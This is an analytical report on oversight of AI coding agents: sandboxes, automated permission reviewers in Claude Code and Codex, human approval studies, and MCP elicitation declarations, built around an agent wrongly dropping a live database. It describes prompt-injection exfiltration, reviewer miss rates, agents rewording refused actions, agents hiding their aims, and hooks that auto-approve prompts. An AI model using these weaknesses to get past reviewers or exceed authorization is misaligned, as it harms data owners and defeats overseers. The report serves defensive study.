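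The weakest part of a boundary is often the part a company built itself. Anthropic found that widely used isolation software held up across its own products, and that the flaws were in the components it had added. An owner is therefore usually safer using an established container or virtual machine than designing their own sandbox.

A boundary can also take effect too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three faults in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. It fixed them by making Claude Code wait to read a project's settings until the user has agreed to trust the folder.

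### Harm within the limits

Containment can't prevent a harmful action that the agent has permission to take. If the cleanup job is allowed to drop any test database, it could drop one that a colleague has spent a week preparing, even with the account, the sandbox and the virtual machine all working correctly.

The same problem affected Cowork. Its sandbox has to allow connections to Anthropic's own service for the product to work. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude send the user's documents to someone else's account on that service. The sandbox let the documents through because their destination was on the approved list. Anthropic fixed the fault by checking whose account each request uses, and it now treats approving a domain as allowing everything an agent can do there.

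Narrower permissions reduce this kind of harm, but only as far as the owner can describe the difference between good and bad actions in advance. It is easy to write a rule that limits the agent to databases named test_, but limiting it to databases that nobody still needs requires someone or something to look at the particular case. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a guide to having a second model approve actions, advises owners whose reviewer gets too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox first. The reviewer then has fewer requests to judge, most of which a fixed rule couldn't settle.

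## The case for an automated reviewer when no person is available

When the build job tries to drop the "customers" database overnight, a second model can review the call even though no person is available. It could compare the call with the owner's instruction to clear out old test data, find no mention of a customer database, and block it. It could also allow the job's harmless drops, whereas a server that fails closed would refuse them all.

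The owner can also screen actions with a fixed rule. The rule gives the same result every time, so it is the better choice for blocking anything the owner never wants to happen. A model is most useful for decisions that fixed rules leave open.

Claude Code's reviewer launched on March 24, 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*), and OpenAI added one to Codex, called Auto-review, a month later. Auto mode, which uses Claude Code's reviewer, is now the usual starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions, but OpenAI's permissions guide (Chinese edition, *权限*) still recommends asking the user for most tasks.

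### What reaches the reviewer

Claude Code applies the owner's fixed rules first, and a call decided by those rules normally skips the reviewer. File reads and most edits inside the project folder also skip it. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands and calls to MCP servers. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends very broad allow rules, such as one that permits any Python program, because they would let the riskiest commands through unreviewed. Narrow rules stay in force, so if the owner has allowed the drop tool, "drop customers" runs without review.

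The reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls other than read-only lookups, and the project's written instructions for Claude. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the results of its tool calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the explanations are withheld because the agent could use them to talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and the results because hostile instructions tend to arrive in them. The drawback is that the reviewer also misses useful facts in those results. For example, it doesn't see a list of databases that marks "customers" as live, so it has to judge an action on that database from the name.

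Codex's reviewer handles only requests that would otherwise wait for a person, such as requests to leave the sandbox or call a tool labeled destructive. OpenAI gives it the agent's visible messages and tool results, but not its hidden reasoning, and lets it make read-only checks. The reviewer could therefore find out that "customers" is live.

More information doesn't reliably help reviewers catch unauthorized actions, however. In *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), reviewers let through 58% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized with their usual inputs, 62% with tool results added, and 59% with current details of the target added as well. With both additions, Claude Sonnet 5 missed fewer of these actions and GPT-5.6 Luna missed more. The extra information did reduce the share of authorized actions that the reviewers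 wrongly blocked, from 25% to 16%.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes a different kind of evidence, a report of what the command did when it ran. The system keeps the result only if a model approves it. This suits changes to local files, but a drop command sent to a remote database would probably take effect before the model read the report.

### After a refusal or a failure

When Codex's reviewer refuses an action, Codex tells the agent why and instructs it to find a materially safer approach or ask the user. After three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, Codex aborts the agent's current turn. Claude Code originally ended an unattended run after repeated refusals, but it now lets the agent continue. This lets more jobs finish, but each time an agent rewords a refused action, the reviewer could wrongly approve it.

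Both products block an action if the reviewer returns no usable answer. In Codex, the action doesn't run if the review can't start, times out, or returns a result that Codex can't interpret. Claude Code also denies the action, and an unattended run usually continues. But after ten responses in a row without a verdict from Anthropic's server, the run ends with an error, and the owner would find in the morning that the job had failed but the database was intact.

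Neither Claude Code nor Codex reviews unattended runs by default. In Claude Code, the owner has to choose auto mode for them. Codex's reviewer works only under a policy that allows approval requests. OpenAI's sample settings for a read-only build job turn those requests off, so only the sandbox limits what the agent can do.

### How often the reviewers are wrong

A reviewer can let a harmful action through or block a harmless one. The makers' own tests give these rates for harmful actions:

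| Reviewer | Harmful actions tested | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, using Sonnet 4.6 | 52 real actions that went further than the user wanted | 17% |
| Claude Code, using Sonnet 4.6 | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders | 5.7% |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | 1,053 dangerous commands planted in a study | 11% |
| Codex, April 2026 | Synthetic actions that went too far, number not published | 9.7% |
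| Codex, April 2026 | Synthetic attacks using hidden instructions, number not published | 0.7% |

The 17% figure is the most relevant to the running example because it comes from mistakes Claude made in real sessions. But it is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Claude Code's reviewer now uses Sonnet 5 by default, so the current rate may differ.

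Codex's 0.7% rate covers only three kinds of attack. When Trębacz and colleagues included other categories, such as destructive deletions, the rate rose to 9.8%. They add that the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because it rated them as not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed.

Anthropic found that Claude Code's reviewer blocked harmless actions in 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The closest figure from OpenAI is that Codex's reviewer refused 0.9% of a sample of requests that users had approved. Some of those refusals may have been correct, since users can approve harmful requests.

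Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 calls, of which 10 are harmful. Using the 17% rate for Claude Code and the 9.7% rate for Codex, the expected errors are:

| Gate | Harmful calls let through, of 10 | Harmless calls blocked, of 9,990 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
| Claude Code's reviewer | 1.7 | 40 |
| Claude Code's first stage alone | 0.7 | 849 |
| Codex's reviewer | 1.0 | 90 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 9,990 |

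Claude Code's reviewer works in two stages. A fast filter blocks anything doubtful, and a slower check then reconsiders what the filter blocked. The second stage allows about 800 harmless calls that the filter had blocked, but it also lets one more harmful call through. Only about 8 of the 48 calls that the reviewer still blocks are harmful. Anthropic considers this tolerable because a wrongly blocked agent usually finds another way to do the task. Codex's figure of 90 would be much lower in ordinary use, since most actions stay inside the sandbox and never reach the reviewer. In OpenAI's illustration of its internal use, the reviewer checked only 720 of 10,000 actions and refused seven.

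Claude Code did better still in an outside test that Anthropic commissioned, but the test reveals little about the reviewer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with hidden instructions meant to mislead the agent. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models tested in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without a reviewer, so there was almost nothing for the reviewer to catch. In Codex, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review.

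The study of authorization scope found far higher error rates:

| Product | Out-of-scope actions let through | The same, with the scope stated | Authorized actions blocked | The same, with the scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% of 24 | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% of 84 | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code, from Alibaba | 80% of 35 | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Codex's reviewer approved 92% of the out-of-scope actions and 90% of the authorized ones, so its approval was almost no evidence that the user had authorized an action. Stating the scope explicitly made all three reviewers much more accurate. These sets are small, and the actions in them may be harder to judge than those in ordinary traffic.

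The difference could decide whether a server should rely on a reviewer. With the earlier costs, the server should refuse drops if more than one in 31 is a mistake. If one in 20 of the agent's proposed drops is a mistake, and Claude Code's reviewer performs at Anthropic's published rates, about one in 110 of the drops it approves would be a mistake, and the server should run them. At the rates the scope study found for Codex, about one in 20 approved drops would still be a mistake, and the server should refuse them. Stating the scope would lower that to about one in 80, and the server should run them. The owner of a nightly job should therefore write down exactly which databases the agent may drop, even if a reviewer checks each drop.

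### Why an owner might want one

An automated reviewer doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's August study, its block rate stayed flat however long the session lasted, while paid testers shown the same commands caught far fewer of them and did worse as prompts accumulated. The reviewer also processes every call it receives in full, including long commands that a busy person might skim.

An automated reviewer also makes long runs practical. In OpenAI's illustration, the agent stopped to ask the user three times instead of 720. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a customer whose unattended jobs compile daily notes from several work applications. The reviewer refused at least one action in about 10% of that team's sessions, though the figure doesn't show how many refusals were correct.

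How much an automated reviewer helps depends on what it replaces. Anthropic considers auto mode's 17% miss rate a large improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who review each action carefully. It advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Dropping a live customer database, as in the running example, is clearly such a change, so Anthropic wouldn't recommend relying on auto mode there.

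### Mistakes that the agent and reviewer share

Both companies use one of their own models to review another. If Claude mistakes "customers" for a test copy, a second Claude model might make the same mistake.

The companies reply that the reviewer has a different job from the agent. Trębacz and colleagues argue that an agent working to finish a task may treat an approval gate as an obstacle, whereas the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. Anthropic also withholds the agent's explanations from the reviewer, so the reviewer can't simply adopt the agent's reasoning. When Anthropic included both the explanations and tool results, the reviewer did worse at judging actions that went too far.

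These measures help, but the published figures don't show how often the two models make the same mistake. Anthropic's 52 real cases all began with an error by Claude, so the 17% miss rate already includes any errors the models share. That rate is three times the one for synthetic attempts to send out data. The gap could come from shared errors or from real cases being harder to judge.

A stronger reviewer from the same company may not solve the problem. OpenAI reports that more powerful models did better in its tests, but in the scope study, Codex and Qwen Code had no fewer misses with stronger reviewers. Claude Code's misses fell, but only because the stronger model declined to answer and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. With that model, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 authorized actions, up from 23.

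The reviewer is also a poor safeguard against an agent that deliberately hides its aims. Trębacz and colleagues warn that such an agent could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where nothing reviews its actions.

### Whether a model's approval counts as consent

A model has no authority of its own to approve the loss of a company's customer records, so Anthropic has the reviewer look for consent the user has already given. Under Anthropic's rules, asking Claude to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history, but asking it to force-push a particular branch does. By the same test, an instruction to clear out test data doesn't authorize dropping "customers".

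The reviewer most often fails at judging whether the user has consented. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had correctly identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission to take the action.

Another reply is that people can delegate decisions. A manager who lets an assistant sign for deliveries has agreed in advance to accept what the assistant signs for. Similarly, an owner who turns on auto mode has arguably agreed to what it approves. This is more convincing for the build job, where somebody had to choose auto mode, than for a desktop user who got it by default. Claude Code shows the desktop user a notice but doesn't ask them to agree. It does ask people to accept responsibility before their first interactive session with prompts and safety checks turned off.

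An owner also can't delegate authority they don't have. A junior developer who isn't allowed to delete the customer records can't give a reviewer that right by switching modes. A model's approval is therefore best understood as a judgment that the user has consented, or as a decision within limits the owner set, rather than as new consent to this particular deletion.

### Who answers for the decision

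If the reviewer wrongly approves the drop, whoever set up the job is arguably accountable, as they would be for an ordinary script, even though no person decided to delete that database. Records make that accountability easier to enforce. Codex keeps transcripts of its reviews by default, and its app can show how the reviewer rated an action's risk and the user's authorization.

But the owner may have configured the job months earlier and known nothing about this deletion. Sterz and colleagues' account of oversight ties responsibility to knowledge, so it would hold the owner responsible more for trusting a reviewer with live data than for the individual deletion. For high-risk systems, an automated reviewer alone would also not satisfy the AI Act, which requires deployers to assign oversight to people.

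### Whether the client has oversight capacity

A client that relies only on an automated reviewer does not have oversight capacity. It can hold the drop until the reviewer answers and block it if the reviewer refuses, but it doesn't show the call to a person in time to stop it, and nobody with the authority to refuse is present. A server that requires a person's confirmation should treat this client like the unattended build job. If the client reported its reviewer's approval as the user's answer, it would be misdeclaring what it can do.

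A server could still reasonably let such a client make changes that people can undo, where an occasional wrong approval does little harm. For actions that need a person, Claude Code already distinguishes the user's approval from the reviewer's. If a server's author marks a tool as requiring the user, an interactive session in auto mode sends the call to the user instead of the reviewer.

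## Whether people who are asked catch bad actions

Asking a person to approve the database drop helps only if that person notices that "customers" isn't a test database. When Anthropic tested 1,053 people in 2026, 86% approved a clearly dangerous command. People did better in some smaller experiments, partly because of what the prompts showed them.

Doubts about human oversight are older than AI agents. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and argued that people can't do the oversight these policies expect of them, so the policies give false reassurance and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. He proposed requiring agencies to show that oversight works before they rely on it. Later research provides some of that evidence for AI agents by measuring how often people stop bad actions and what changes that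 rate.

### What users approve in practice

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. A high approval rate is consistent with careful review, because most requests are harmless. If one request in 200 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of all requests. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, so they don't approve everything by reflex. They may find more to disagree with in a plan than in a single command.

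Anthropic also studied how people's habits change with experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions do so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes this as a move from approving each step to stepping in when something looks wrong.

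Interruptions show that users are paying some attention, but not that they catch dangerous actions in time. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The most common reason for intervening, reported by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% had intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a user watching it would have had very little time to interrupt.

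### Experiments with planted mistakes

To measure how many bad actions people catch, researchers can plant some. Anthropic's testers did coding work in a test environment, knowing that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, a dangerous command replaced the ordinary one in a permission prompt.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful actions. In one scenario, the user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. The agent then asks to send the auditor `report.csv`, a file it built from the raw invoices. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks harmless, so the request itself gives no sign of the problem.

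Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as permanently deleting an old timesheet.

Two other experiments tested whether people notice problems without a prompt about a specific action. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) had 303 people do everyday and professional tasks with an agent set up to mislead them. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) had 36 programmers check an agent's code, some of which contained a defect that the automatic checks missed.

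| Experiment | What people had to catch | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One clearly dangerous command per session | 14% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Actions that broke the user's limits | 45% with a basic prompt, 76% with the best display |
| Yan, with a prompt for every action | Actions beyond the user's request | 60% |
| Li and colleagues | Signs that the agent was misleading them | 9% with a fixed notice, 25% with interrupting alerts |
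| Dissanayake and colleagues | Hidden defects in finished code | 39% |

These rates aren't directly comparable. Every second request Hossain's volunteers saw was harmful, so they had good reason to stay alert, while a developer might see one harmful request in several hundred. Anthropic's study is closer to ordinary work in this respect, but its testers had no project of their own to lose, and the company was arguing for its automated reviewer.

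Some of the approvals in Yan's study may not have been mistakes. When the assistant asked to call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested, 88% of the people asked to approve each action allowed the call. They blocked 68% of the other actions.

People's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have caught the problem. Dissanayake's programmers failed to fix the hidden defect in 43 cases where they also rated their confidence, and in 34 of those they rated it four or five out of five.

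### Too many prompts

Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a likely reason, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also suggests habit and pressure to deliver. But testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, so showing fewer prompts can solve only part of the problem.

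Yan's study also gives little support to the idea that people do better with fewer, more serious prompts. For one group of 44 people, a model approved eight routine actions and left ten for them to decide, including all seven that went too far. They blocked those seven 54% of the time, compared with 60% for the group that saw all 18 prompts. A day with 18 prompts may be too short to cause much fatigue, so fewer prompts could still help over longer sessions. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated longer sessions and concluded that fewer prompts help only if the remaining prompts are the ones that matter. That result depends on assumptions about how quickly people tire.

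A third group of 35 people set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. They saw about 11 prompts each but blocked only 40% of the actions that went too far. Participants had approved most of the actions that got through. They may have felt that their rules already protected them, though Yan didn't test this.

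There is better evidence for making warnings harder to ignore. In the study by Li and colleagues, 9% of people noticed a risk with a fixed notice, 20% with a reminder that stayed on the screen, and 25% with alerts that interrupted their work. But people who missed the risk often trusted the agent more after seeing the stronger warnings, because they took the warnings as a sign of a well-designed system.

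Another option is to ask about a group of actions at once, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends because people can then judge related actions together. Developers already do some of their oversight before a run starts. The 17 interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) set limits and plan with the agent, as well as monitoring it and reviewing its work. The rejection rate for plans suggests that users would examine one list of the databases the agent wants to drop more critically than a series of prompts, but it doesn't show that they would notice "customers" on the list.

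### Prompts that don't show what will happen

Most approval prompts in today's products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Even a careful reader may not be able to tell what such a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. In *Shall We Approve?*, an agent proposes `make clean && make` in two projects, and the prompt would look the same in both even though the command is harmful in only one.

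Hossain and colleagues tested how much better people do with more information. Each of their four groups saw a different display:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's original limits and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
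| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last display showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. The display didn't label this a violation, so the person still had to compare the action with the user's instruction.

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The benefit of also stating the effect is uncertain. With only 20 people per display, the results are consistent with anything from 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to four points more. Stating the effect made no difference when the harm depended on a chain of several steps. The fuller displays take more effort to read, and answering 50 prompts a day would take about 14 minutes longer with the last display than with the first.

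A statement of effect can also mislead people if it's wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that listed a task's requirements and put a green tick beside each one the agent classified as met. The 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, had to decide whether the agent's answers were correct. They took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject an answer with the display, compared with 271 without it. But their overall accuracy barely changed, at 77% compared with 73%, and when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of seven.

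The ticks were based on the agent's own reasoning, so if the agent wrongly believed it had met a requirement, the display still showed a tick. Hossain and colleagues avoid this by taking the facts from a separate record of what the agent did. The prompt for the drop should likewise take the word "live" from the database's own records, because the agent believes that "customers" is a test copy.

Developers could also show a preview of the result or make the action reversible. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends dry runs and recycle bins, and *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests stating in the prompt whether an action can be undone. Nobody seems to have tested whether these features help people catch mistakes, and an undo option might even make people less careful. The main benefit of an undo option is that it limits the damage from mistakes people miss. If the server kept a dropped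 database for a week and could restore it in an hour, wrongly approving the drop would do about as much harm as breaking a build.

### Reviewers who can't judge the action

Dissanayake and colleagues recorded where their programmers' checks failed. In 65 of the 71 cases with a hidden defect, the programmer did more than run the required check. But the programmers tested something relevant to the task in only 40 cases, and produced evidence of the defect in only 35. In five of those 35, the programmer didn't recognize what the evidence meant.

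Choosing the right test takes knowledge. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

General expertise doesn't always help. Li and colleagues found that technical experts were often easier to mislead, and that people with a master's degree or doctorate noticed fewer problems than people with less education. How easily someone could check the agent's work mattered more. Alerts that interrupted people raised the share who noticed a problem from 10% to 50% in a search task, but only from 8% to 15% in a travel-planning task, which had much more to check. By the same reasoning, a support manager who knows that "customers" is in daily use may review the drop better than an expert programmer who has never seen the database.

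Watching an agent also doesn't fully make up for not knowing what to look for. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), people supervised an agent as it used websites designed to manipulate visitors. Supervision helped avoid the manipulation, but it narrowed people's attention and added to their mental load.

Feedback may help reviewers improve. Dissanayake's programmers fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first half of the study and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions did. Practice could explain some of this. Seeing the agent fail also seemed to make them briefly more alert. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. That second result comes from six people.

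### Users who switch approval off

Many users turn off some or all of the permission prompts. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had turned off all permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

There is reasonable evidence that approval prompts are part of the reason users switch approval off. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. It concludes that frequent, uninformative prompts push users toward allowing everything. But this evidence comes from people's own accounts and reports of things that went wrong. A firmer test would randomly assign users different numbers of prompts and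 count how many switch approval off.

Warning people about the risks probably won't be enough to make them review actions closely. Among the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 70% of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how much people used agents. Developers who reviewed code carefully weren't reliably careful about actions. 61% of those who closely checked most or all of an agent's code often approved some actions without close review, compared with 67% of the rest.

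Designers can limit the damage by narrowing what "Always Allow" covers. The system tested in *Options, Not Clicks* restricts each of these approvals to a particular tool and range of arguments, so a user who clicked "Always Allow" to dismiss a prompt about "test_copy" would still get a prompt about "customers".

### What this means for the four approaches

The table repeats the earlier calculations with measured rates to show how many mistakes would remain among the drops that people approve. As before, suppose that one in 20 proposed drops is a mistake, and that refusing is better if more than one in 31 is a mistake. Anthropic didn't publish how many harmless commands its testers approved, so the first row assumes they approved all of them.

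| Who approves the drop | Mistakes among approved drops |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | 1 in 23 |
| Hossain's volunteers, with a short description | 1 in 33 |
| Hossain's volunteers, with the combined effect stated | 1 in 68 |

**Refusing when nobody can be asked.** These results weaken the case for treating the desktop user's approval as much safer, though not the case for refusing the build job's drop. If that user is no more attentive than Anthropic's testers, the server should refuse the drop even after they approve it. A server that uses elicitation to approve an action therefore needs to state plainly what the user will lose. The company could also follow Green's advice and test its approval step before relying on it, by planting a harmless imitation of a dangerous request and counting how many people reject it.

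**Running the action and trusting the host.** The earlier example assumed that people who see the host's dialog stop four-fifths of mistakes. None of these experiments found a rate that high, and Anthropic's testers stopped about one in seven. At that rate, the server should refuse the drop even if a person has approved every call in the host's dialog. The case for trusting the host is stronger if its dialog repeats the user's instruction, as the two best displays in Hossain's study did.

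**Limiting what the agent can reach.** This evidence supports containment most, because a read-only account protects "customers" whether or not anyone reads the approval prompt. Sandboxing also reduces the number of prompts. But since people miss most dangerous commands even early in a session, owners shouldn't expect them to catch those the sandbox lets through.

**Using an automated reviewer.** Anthropic's reviewer blocked 800 of the dangerous commands that its testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that the reviewer allowed. That's strong evidence for using a reviewer on obviously dangerous commands, though reviewers have done much worse at judging whether a user authorized an action. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto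 mode. Users weren't assigned to these modes at random, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

A reviewer can lose much of its benefit if it passes doubtful actions to a person. In Yan's study, the model flagged all seven actions that went too far, and people then approved 46% of them. For an action like dropping a live database, the owner may do better to have the reviewer block it outright and require anyone who wants it done to do it by hand.

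## Whether a client's declaration can be believed

An attentive user can't stop the database drop if the server's question never reaches them. The client fills in a field that indicates whether the server can ask the user questions, and nothing in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) checks that the field is accurate. MCP warns against basing security decisions on a client's self-reported name. The warning doesn't cover capabilities, which clients report in the same part of the same message and which servers have to act on.

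A client's answers are as hard to check as its declaration. The Model Context Protocol defines "accept" as explicit approval by the user, but a server that receives "accept" can't tell whether anyone read the question.

A declaration can be wrong in several ways, most of which don't require anyone to lie:

| Kind | What is wrong | What could happen to the drop |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated | The client declares elicitation, but software answers the questions | The server runs it on an approval that nobody gave |
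| Stale | The declaration used to be true | The server asks a user who has left |
| Mixed up | The declaration belongs to another client | The server treats the build job as the desktop application |
| Relayed | A gateway passes on a declaration that it can't check | The server relies on a client it has no contact with |
| Too coarse | The approval gate covers less than its owner assumes | Another tool deletes the same data without a prompt |
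| Understated | The client could ask its user but doesn't declare it | The server refuses, or runs the drop without asking a user who is present |

### Software that answers for the user

According to Model Context Protocol's *Protocol Features*, the official Python library declares elicitation automatically when a developer gives it a callback, the function that handles servers' questions. This stops developers from building a working dialog and forgetting to declare it. But the library declares elicitation regardless of what the function does.

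Developers often start from sample code. Several of AWS's sample callbacks print the server's question about deleting a file called "important-file" and then accept the deletion. Cloudflare's template fails much more safely, because it raises an error until the developer replaces it with a real dialog. A client built on the unfinished template still overstates what it can do, but a server that insists on an explicit "accept" won't run the action.

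In Claude Code, one of the owner's hooks can answer a server's question before any dialog appears. In Anthropic's harmless example, an issue tracker repeatedly prompts for a project, and a script fills in the same one each time. The script responds only if the form contains that one field, so other questions still reach the user. A script with a looser check could also accept "Delete the LIVE database 'customers'?", and the server would receive an ordinary approval.

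Another type of hook runs after the user has answered and can change the answer. Anthropic warns that a script that always returns "accept" will turn a refusal into an approval. The client would have shown the question to a person and waited for the answer, but the person's refusal wouldn't have taken effect. A hook's own refusal can also fail to take effect. From version 2.1.105 until a fix in 2.1.284, Claude Code ignored one of the formats that a hook could use to refuse a question or block an answer.

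A hook script could also allow a call while someone is still reading about it. When Claude Code sends a permission request to a developer's own approval program, it runs any hooks for that request at the same time and follows whichever decides first.

Server authors can get a stronger guarantee from Claude Code by marking a tool as requiring user interaction. A hook can't approve calls to that tool, because Claude Code can't confirm that the hook consulted anyone. According to Anthropic's guide for developers, these calls reach the application's approval callback even if a rule already allows them, but the developer writes that callback and could make it approve everything.

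Codex can also answer without the user, usually by refusing. A setting in OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* controls whether Codex shows elicitations to the user or rejects them automatically. An automatic rejection protects the database, but the server's log could record a decision that nobody made. Another setting, in OpenAI's *Sample Configuration*, sends "eligible" approval prompts to an automated reviewer instead of the user. If elicitations are eligible, a server could receive a model's judgment as if it were the user's answer.

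*MCP Server Elicitations in Codex CLI*, a guide on an independent site, reports that Codex automatically accepts every elicitation when the owner has turned off both approvals and the sandbox. This is weaker evidence than OpenAI's own documentation. If the guide is right, the owner's settings determine whether a person answers an elicitation or Codex automatically refuses or accepts it. The server can't detect which of these applies unless Codex changes its declaration to match the settings.

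### Old declarations and other clients' declarations

Cloudflare's agents hibernate when idle. Cloudflare's library saves the kinds of question an agent has declared, so the declaration survives hibernation. The callbacks exist only in memory, so the agent has to attach them again when it starts up.

This normally works, because the start-up code runs when the agent wakes. The saved declaration could be wrong if a developer has since removed a callback or the start-up code fails. A more ordinary problem is that the callback is restored but the user closed the browser tab days ago. Cloudflare reports no such failures, and an unanswered question shouldn't lead to a deletion. A stale declaration is dangerous mainly when a server treats a failed prompt as approval, as Okta's tests required for some operations.

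In *Isolate Stateless Requests in Ephemeral Sessions per SEP-2567*, koic (2026) explains that the Ruby library's stateless mode stored each client's name and capabilities on a single object shared by all requests. Because of this fault, requests that arrived at the same time could pick up another client's details, and those details stayed on the object afterwards. The build job's call could then have appeared to come from a client that supports elicitation.

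The practical risk was smaller than it sounds because the library, in this mode, raised an error if a server tried to send a question, so the mix-up couldn't produce a false "accept". But it could mislead a server that used the declaration only to decide which tools to offer. In June 2026, koic proposed giving each request its own temporary session and adding a test to check that the shared object stays unchanged.

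### Gateways and other routes to the same deletion

AWS's gateway passes on its client's declaration, including the kinds of question the client supports. If the client can show forms but can't open web pages, the server receives the same limits. This is about as accurate as a gateway can be, but the gateway can't correct a client that overstates its abilities. The server also has less information than it would from a direct connection, because it reaches the client through the gateway, which replaces the identifiers on the questions it forwards.

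A client's declaration can be true and still give false reassurance, as with Couchbase's server. The server shows prompts only for tools that an operator lists. If the operator lists `delete_document_by_id` but not `run_sql_plus_plus_query`, a general query tool, an agent can use the query tool to delete the same document without a prompt. Couchbase warns about this, but listing the query tool would also trigger a prompt for every harmless search.

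The client has done nothing wrong, because it declared only that it can ask questions, while the operator wants every deletion to prompt one. MongoDB's server comes closer to what the operator wants by checking some queries for steps that write data, but such a check works only for operations its author anticipated.

### Users whom the server never asks

A client can fail to declare that a user is at the screen. Under the July 2026 protocol, a developer can cause this by leaving elicitation out of a single request, so AWS advises including it in every request that might lead to a question. With Cloudflare's library, an agent declares nothing until its developer registers a callback.

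Understating what a client can do is safe only if the server's fallback is safe. If the server fails closed, the user loses a tool they could have used safely. If it fails open, as Couchbase's and MongoDB's servers do, it runs the drop without asking, even though the user is there to answer. AWS's sample server code falls back to a default action after any error, so a broken connection has the same result as a client that can't ask.

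A client can also declare elicitation correctly but fail to deliver the answer. *MCP Server Elicitations in Codex CLI* reports that Codex used to send approvals in a format that didn't match the specification. It also describes the reverse case, in which another program used Codex as a server but couldn't answer its questions. The calls waited forever, partly because Codex hadn't checked what the program supported. The fix was to deny the action after 30 seconds.

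MCP has no standard way for a client to declare that a person will be available later. A scripted Claude Code run can pause at a tool call and exit, and the program that started it can collect an answer and resume the run. Anthropic sets no time limit for the answer, although Claude Code deletes the saved session after 30 days by default. The build job could use this to hold the drop until morning, as long as the agent made only one call at that point. If it made several, Claude Code ignores the pause and applies its usual permission rules.

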